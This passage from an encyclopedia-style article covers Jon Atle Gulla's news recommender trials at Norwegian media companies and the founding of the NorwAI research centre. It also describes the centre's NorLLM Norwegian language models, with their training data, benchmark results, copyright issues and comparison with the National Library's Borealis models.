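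Adressa's logs are good evidence of when people read, how quickly stories age and which articles attract the same readers, but much weaker evidence of what people value, because a click can reflect a story's place on the page or a tempting headline. The data come from one local newspaper in one winter, several months before Norway's 2017 election, so they cannot show how a recommender would behave during a campaign. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek add that Adressa's categories mostly describe the area a story covers, not its subject. This makes it hard to test whether a recommender offers a good mix of topics. The articles' text could help, and NTNU offered it on request in 2018, but by May 2025 the links in the dataset no longer worked.

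### Results in newsrooms

A log records only what people read without the new recommender, so a newspaper has to try the recommender to find out whether it changes what readers do. Gulla and colleagues' 2021 article collects several such trials at Scandinavian media companies.

The most ambitious project was at iTromsø, a local newspaper that personalized the entire front page of its mobile site in 2015. Editors could still replace the top story, and the system mixed in some unexpected stories. Compared with the year before, front-page clicks rose 10%, from 22,238 to 24,516 a day, and average reading time per story rose from 54 to 62 seconds.

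Gulla and colleagues also report 20% more mobile readers and a 31% rise in total reading time, to 120,833 hours over five months. That total is the number of readers multiplied by the average session length, so the "readers" must be visits, and the 31% is not a separate finding. No comparison group kept the old front page, so the effect of personalization cannot be separated from that of other changes, such as people's growing use of phones for news. The researchers warn that attention to clicks and reading times may have changed what iTromsø's journalists covered and how they wrote.

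In 2017 Altaposten, another local newspaper, tested whether recommendations could revive interest in old stories. Widening the choice from stories up to two days old to those up to four weeks old raised click rates by 17% on mobiles and 42% on desktop computers. In a second test, extending the limit from 12 weeks to a year raised them by 23% and 37%. These gains are surprising because a typical news story has a life of only half a day. Gulla and colleagues suggest that readers may have run out of recent news and might tire of old stories later. Each setting ran for only three weeks, which was too short to show whether they would.

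The state broadcaster NRK recommended television programmes rather than articles. Viewers chose a programme from the list at the bottom of the page in about 12% of cases, and the share rose to 20% when personalized recommendations replaced the list. They were also 58% more likely to watch a recommended programme to the end, although 97.5% of viewings still stopped early.

Gulla and colleagues call the improvements moderate and the results sometimes inconclusive. Companies often changed several things at once, so it was hard to tell which one had helped. This is a fairly cautious verdict from a group with an interest in the technology. One co-author worked for Polaris Media, which had introduced the system at iTromsø, and another for Schibsted, later a NorwAI partner.

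Unlike Google News, which relies on automatic selection and advertising, the companies kept editors involved and hoped to turn visitors into subscribers. They therefore often cared more about reading time than clicks. Many also used simpler methods. The newspaper group Amedia, for example, recommended stories to groups of similar readers rather than to individuals.

### Privacy

Personalized news requires a record of what people read, which can hint at their health, politics or sexual orientation. Gulla and colleagues cite a 2016 survey of more than 38,000 people in 19 European countries. About 46% thought more personalized news put their privacy at greater risk, while 56% worried about missing important information and 53% about missing challenging viewpoints. In a German survey of 1,065 people, 82% said they were concerned about their data privacy.

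Readers behaved very differently when iTromsø let them turn personalization off. Only 0.9% did so, and only 3.5% looked at what the newspaper had recorded about them. Gulla and colleagues conclude that people seem to think the benefits outweigh the risks. They may be right, but most people leave default settings alone, and readers who never looked at their data had little idea what they might object to. A better test would ask new readers to choose between a personalized and an ordinary front page, with neither as the default.

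## Founding NorwAI and building Norwegian language models

By 2020 Gulla had worked for about fifteen years on projects that combined public research money with companies' own data. Two were SFIs: Information Access Disruptions (iAD), on search, and the IO Center, on integrated operations, in which oil companies use real-time data to help run offshore fields from land. Newspapers and broadcasters took part in the news recommendation projects. NTNU also had a joint project on AI and big data with the bank DNB. NorwAI (2021) describes a postdoctoral post in that project as closely connected to the centre's work on language technology and recommender systems.

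### A centre for industrial AI

In June 2020 the Research Council of Norway picked 22 new SFIs, which would share about NOK 2.1 billion. One was the Norwegian Centre for Research-Based Artificial Intelligence Innovation (CRAI), later renamed NorwAI. The telecoms company Telenor promised the centre NOK 11.8 million, and the centre was due to start on 1 October 2020, according to Telenor's *AI innovation set to accelerate due to new research powerhouse*. The partners had changed the name by the time SINTEF, the research institute that helps NTNU run the centre, published *These are fields in which Norway can lead the way*. NorwAI counts October as its start but held its kick-off in mid-November, according to NorwAI's *Yes, we love ribbon cutting* (2021).

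NTNU, SINTEF and Telenor did not explain in their announcements why Gulla became director. His experience may explain the choice, though this is an inference. He had already worked with several companies in the bid, including DNV, Schibsted and NRK, and probably few Norwegian computer science professors had as much experience of both SFIs and business.

The competition was hard to win. The Research Council invites bids only about every five years. International experts judge the science, other panels judge the potential for innovation, and the council assesses relevance. In February 2021 NorwAI put its budget at almost NOK 300 million, of which about 100 million came from the Research Council. Telenor had earlier put the total at 260 million. By either figure the partners pay well over half, so they have a strong say in what the centre does. SINTEF's *NorwAI* gives 2028 as the centre's final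 year.

The research partners are NTNU, SINTEF, the Norwegian Computing Center and the universities of Oslo and Stavanger. Among the partner companies, media companies and banks are mainly interested in personalized services and Norwegian language models, while industrial firms such as Kongsberg Digital are more interested in digital twins, computer models of physical equipment that are kept up to date with sensor data. Since 2020, Statnett, which runs the national power grid, has joined, and Retriever, a media-monitoring company, is no longer on NorwAI's list of members.

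Gulla runs the centre with research director Kerstin Bach, who took over in October 2023, and innovation director Till Christopher Lech of SINTEF. The executive board consists of partner representatives. Sven Størmer Thaulow has chaired it from the start, first as an executive at Schibsted and now at the marketplace company Vend. Several of Gulla's earlier collaborators are on the management team, including Terje Brasethvik from the ontology research, Jon Espen Ingvaldsen from Businesscape and Özlem Özgöbek from the news projects.

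### Gulla's aims

When the centre opened, Gulla talked mostly about data. He told SINTEF in 2020 that it is difficult to work on AI without large amounts of real data, a problem he knew from his own research on news. He said cooperation across industries would give both researchers and companies access to such data.

In February 2021 he added a second aim, AI that can explain its decisions. Many systems don't show how they reach an answer, and Gulla considered explanations essential if society was to use AI widely. The centre's best-known products, its language models, do little for this aim. A language model computes each word from billions of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, and the reason it gives for an answer may not be the real one.

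By spring 2021 Gulla was promising Norwegian language models "significantly larger and better" than those available, and NorwAI had made them the subject of its first large innovation project. He made his fullest argument for them on 31 January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, when he told NorwAI that Norway should build its own models to keep its digital independence. Otherwise, he said, a few international companies would have a monopoly, and they were unlikely to give Norwegian as much attention as English. He also warned that language models "are not true wikipedias" and that checking their output would be a large research field.

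### The case for and against national models

The technology commentator Hans-Petter Nygård-Hansen thinks Norwegian models are useful but doubts that they make the country sovereign. In *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles*, Nygård-Hansen (2026) discusses Borealis, a family of models that the National Library of Norway built on Google's open Gemma models. Norway decides which Norwegian texts go into Borealis and where it runs, but an American company still supplies the base model. Wilfred Østgulen, the library's IT director, said at the launch that Norway had to work this way to have a chance. The same objection applies to NorwAI's newer models, which build on models from Meta or the French company Mistral.

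Another difficulty is that Norwegian models cannot match the largest international ones in size, as Sigma2, which runs Norway's national supercomputers, concedes in *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026). A foreign model that handles a hundred languages may therefore write better Norwegian than a small model built for Norwegian.

Supporters answer that size matters less in a narrow field. Sigma2 argues that a model refined for a well-defined subject can outperform a far larger one on that subject, and cites Norwegian health care as an area where local testing is essential. In *Norden sammen for bedre språkmodeller*, written for the Language Council of Norway, Teigland (2026) argues that the Nordic countries should develop their own models because they are a small market for the technology giants, whose interests sometimes differ from theirs. Eivind Throndsen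 of Schibsted made a harsher version of this argument for NorwAI in March 2023, saying that private companies would probably do only enough about bias and false statements to avoid trouble with regulators and the public.

Apart from sovereignty, organizations told NorwAI they had practical reasons for wanting an alternative to commercial models, whose Norwegian was poor and which risked sending out sensitive data. A hospital can run a small model on its own machines without sending patient records to an outside provider. Nygård-Hansen, who ran a small Borealis model on a laptop, sees the same advantage.

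Building on open models makes Norwegian groups only partly independent of Google and Mistral. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it whatever those companies decide, but a group that wants a better foundation for its next model depends on them continuing to release theirs for free. The alternative is to train a model from scratch, which NorwAI tried first.

### From NorGPT to Magistral

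In January 2023 NorwAI planned a language model with 20 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. It was to be trained on 18.5 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Schibsted and DNB were on the project's steering committee. The resulting model, NorGPT-23B, had slightly more parameters and was trained on slightly more tokens than planned.

*NorwAI's Large Language Models* (Gulla, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes the whole family, known as NorLLM. The main models are below, with their computing time in hours on a single graphics processor.

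| Model | Released | Parameters (billions) | Starting point | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorGPT-369M | 2023 | 0.37 | None | 1,300 |
| NorGPT-3B | 2023 | 2.95 | None | 2,600 |
| NorLlama-3B | 2023 | 3.07 | None | 2,200 |
| NorGPT-23B | 2023 | 23.03 | None | 53,100 |
| NorwAI-Mistral-7B | 2024 | 7.54 | Mistral-7B | 4,600 |
| NorwAI-Llama2-7B | 2024 | 7.03 | Llama 2 | 4,400 |
| NorwAI-Mixtral-8x7B | 2024 | 47.00 | Mixtral | 31,100 |
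| NorwAI-Magistral-24B | 2025 | 23.85 | Magistral | 22,000 |

Training NorGPT-23B took the equivalent of six years on one processor, but the training corpus was too small. It held about one token per parameter, while a common rule of thumb for training from scratch is about twenty. This is probably why the model did no better than NorGPT-3B, which is an eighth of its size, on most measures in NorwAI's own conversation test.

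From 2024 NorwAI relied mainly on continual pretraining, in which an existing model is trained further on new text. Mistral-7B, for example, had already learned much about language and the world from other companies' data, so NorwAI only had to adapt it with Norwegian text. The researchers also extended its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, so that it split Norwegian words into fewer tokens.

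The corpus grew more than threefold in two years. The table gives its sources in billions of tokens.

| Source | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Library | 3.38 | 9.45 | 21.88 |
| Schibsted, VG and NRK | 1.08 | 2.22 | 5.76 |
| Web crawls | 20.41 | 36.00 | 51.78 |
| Other | 0.13 | 3.33 | 8.58 |
| Total | 25 | 51.15 | 88.45 |

(The columns for 2024 and 2025 add up to slightly less than the totals that Gulla and colleagues give.)

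The partners' share is the clearest sign that the centre achieved Gulla's first aim, since Schibsted and NRK supplied news articles and transcripts that an outside researcher could not easily have obtained. In 2024 the team removed the tweets and Reddit posts it had used the year before. It also added more Nynorsk, the less common of the two official written forms of Norwegian, raising its share of the Norwegian text from 1.1% to 5.2%. This is still well below the 10–15% of the population who write it.

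A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions. To teach two of the models to follow instructions, NorwAI had 53 NTNU students write nearly 5,000 examples over three weeks, mostly about Norwegian culture. One example is a question about which of five feelings people do not associate with having butterflies in the stomach (the answer is grief and anger). Training the 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions took 38 hours of processor time, under 1% of the time used for its continual pretraining.

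The team also tried to improve news summaries with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good output. They rewarded a summary for being close in meaning to one written by a person, measured with the cosine formula Gulla had used on ontologies. Companies usually train the reward on people's choices between two answers. NorGPT-3B improved, but GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, still scored higher on two of the three measures of word overlap.

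Magistral, the newest model in the family, can answer at once or reason first, briefly or at length. Gulla and colleagues recommend it for long documents and complex reasoning, but give no test scores for it.

NorwAI lets Nordic companies, organizations and students use the models for research and experiments. The six models released in summer 2024 had passed 10,000 downloads by November that year. Gulla told NorwAI that this proved there was considerable interest in smaller models. But he also wanted to hear from the people who had downloaded them, since a download does not show that anyone used the model.

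In September 2025, Gulla announced in NorwAI's *A new NorLLM roadmap* a gradual move from general models to fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to one field. This was a sensible choice for a centre that had complained of too little computing power. Projects in construction had begun, and others in health care and finance were to follow. Telenor would host the models so that users did not need powerful machines of their own.

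### How good the models are

The best independent evidence comes from *NorEval* (Mikhailov, Enstad, Samuel and colleagues, 2025), a test suite by researchers at the University of Oslo and the National Library. They tested 19 open models on 24 sets of tasks, all written by people, in nine categories. They rescaled the scores so that guessing gets 0 and the highest possible result gets 100. On questions with four possible answers, guessing gets 25% right, so a model that gets 70% right scores 100 × (70 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 60. The overall score is the average of the nine categories.

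NorwAI-Mistral-7B scored 45.5, the highest of the eight models with about 7 billion parameters that Gulla and colleagues include in their table. It came first in only two of the nine categories, commonsense reasoning and translation, although they write that it performed best across most of them. Its average was the highest of the eight because it had few very weak results. In the full list of 19 models it came eighth, behind NorMistral-11B from the University of Oslo (54.4) and six others, all with at least 8 billion parameters. Mikhailov and colleagues also ranked the models by Borda count, which gives each model points for its place in every task. By that measure NorwAI-Mistral-7B tied for third among the 14 models without instruction training.

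A comparison with the original Mistral-7B is more informative, because it shows what the Norwegian text changed.

| Category | Mistral-7B | NorwAI-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 11.6 | 37.7 |
| Norwegian language | 23.4 | 47.2 |
| Machine translation | 57.5 | 73.2 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 21.1 | 35.9 |
| Summarization | 29.5 | 31.9 |
| Norwegian and world knowledge | 43.5 | 39.5 |
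| Sentiment analysis | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| Truthfulness | 46.0 | 36.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 47.1 | 37.1 |
| Overall | 39.7 | 45.5 |

The model became much better at Norwegian grammar, idioms and translation, but worse at four other tasks, including answering questions about Norway and the world. Further training can overwrite some of what a model learned earlier, which may have happened here. Scores also depend heavily on the base model. Meta's Llama-3-8B scored 47.0 with no extra Norwegian training, and a version adapted by AI Sweden scored 51.3. This supports Nygård-Hansen's point, since a Norwegian team can gain a lot by waiting for a better foreign base model.

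NorwAI's own benchmark, NLEBench, is weaker evidence. Mikhailov and colleagues report that seven of its nine datasets are uncorrected machine translations and that none tests Nynorsk. In the conversation test, all of NorwAI's models beat GPT-3.5 on word overlap. Gulla and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's knowledge of other languages did not transfer to Norwegian, but the measure itself may explain the result, because a good reply may share hardly any words with the reference answer.

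Schibsted ran a test closer to real work, comparing summaries of 51 news articles. Each article had one summary by a journalist, one by GPT-4 and one by the instruction-trained version of NorwAI-Mixtral-8x7B. Evaluators rated each summary from 1 to 5 for qualities such as informativeness and readability, without knowing who or what had written it. NorwAI's model got the highest average rating.

The result is encouraging, and the blind design rules out simple favouritism. Still, 51 articles is a small sample, and Gulla and colleagues call the findings preliminary. Schibsted's news was also part of the training corpus, so the model may have learned its house style. That would be an advantage for Schibsted, but other users could not expect the same benefit.

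Most of the models in these comparisons are old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral-7B from 2023. Beating them is weak evidence of how NorwAI's models compare with the leading systems of late 2026, especially since the report includes no scores for Magistral.

Gulla and colleagues also warn that they have not specifically aligned any model to prevent toxic or offensive output. They leave it to users to check the output, so an organization offering a model to the public would need its own safeguards.

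### Copyrighted text and Borealis

Good Norwegian text is scarce, and publishers own much of the best of it. At the end of 2023 NorwAI, the National Library and the University of Oslo started a joint project, Mímir, to find out how much such text improves language models. NorwAI's *NorLLM* describes them as Norway's three most active groups in this field. The groups trained some models only on freely available material, such as web pages, Wikipedia and government reports, and compared them with models also trained on copyrighted works, used with the rights holders' agreement.

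The researchers reported in 2025 that adding books and newspapers together tended to improve performance, while adding fiction seemed to harm it. One likely reason is that the tests mostly reward factual knowledge and plain prose, which novels are not written to provide. The finding gave publishers an argument for payment, but it does not settle what a fair price is.

NorwAI tried to use less of this material. Gulla said in September 2025 that the coming Magistral model would be free of copyrighted text. The later technical report describes only a substantial reduction in the copyrighted share of the corpus. That corpus includes partners' journalism and many web pages, so Gulla probably meant that the centre would use no text without permission, though even that is hard to guarantee for web crawls.

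In December 2025, the government made an agreement with Kopinor, which licenses copying on behalf of rights holders, to use newspaper text in Norwegian models, according to the National Library of Norway. The state pays NOK 45 million a year. The library released the first full Borealis models in May 2026, with only about 10,000 training tasks from newspapers (National Library of Norway, 2026). Borealis 2.0 followed on 10 August and was the first to use newspapers in both pretraining and fine-tuning, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*.

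The library's AI laboratory, NbAiLab, describes one of the new models in *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*. The model has 26 billion parameters, close to Magistral's 24 billion, and starts from Google's Gemma 4. Its corpus has 47.6 billion words, which is probably about as much text as NorwAI's 88 billion tokens, since a word often takes more than one token. The library repeated its Nynorsk texts about ten times, which raised Nynorsk to 31% of the Norwegian text, compared with 5% in NorwAI's corpus. Borealis should therefore have an advantage in Nynorsk, although repeated text adds less than new text would.

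The library has also done more about safety. It trained the May models to behave well without special instructions, accepting slightly lower scores in most cases. The August preview is less finished, and NbAiLab warns that it is not completely safety-aligned. The licence is broader than NorwAI's because it does not limit users to the Nordic countries or to experiments. However, it forbids them to recreate the training data or to build services mainly for reading the licensed newspapers.

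It is hard to tell which family writes better Norwegian. The library tested its May models with NorEval, but took each model's best result from a different range of settings than Mikhailov and colleagues used, so the library's scores are not comparable with NorwAI's 45.5. A fair comparison would test Magistral and Borealis 2.0 on the same tasks under the same conditions. As of late 2026, Borealis is the stronger candidate for a general national model because it has the newer foundation, a government commission and a legal supply of newspaper text.

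That position may not last. In *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!*, published on 14 October 2026 and addressed to the culture minister, Lubna Jaffery, Kopinor asks how the government can abruptly stop its most important AI project for Norwegian language and understanding of society. Norwegian governments present their budgets in October, so the dispute is probably about money for 2027. Kopinor has an interest in the outcome because it represents the people who receive the payments. NorwAI could not easily take over the work, because it has been moving away from general models since 2025 and its own funding ends in 2028.
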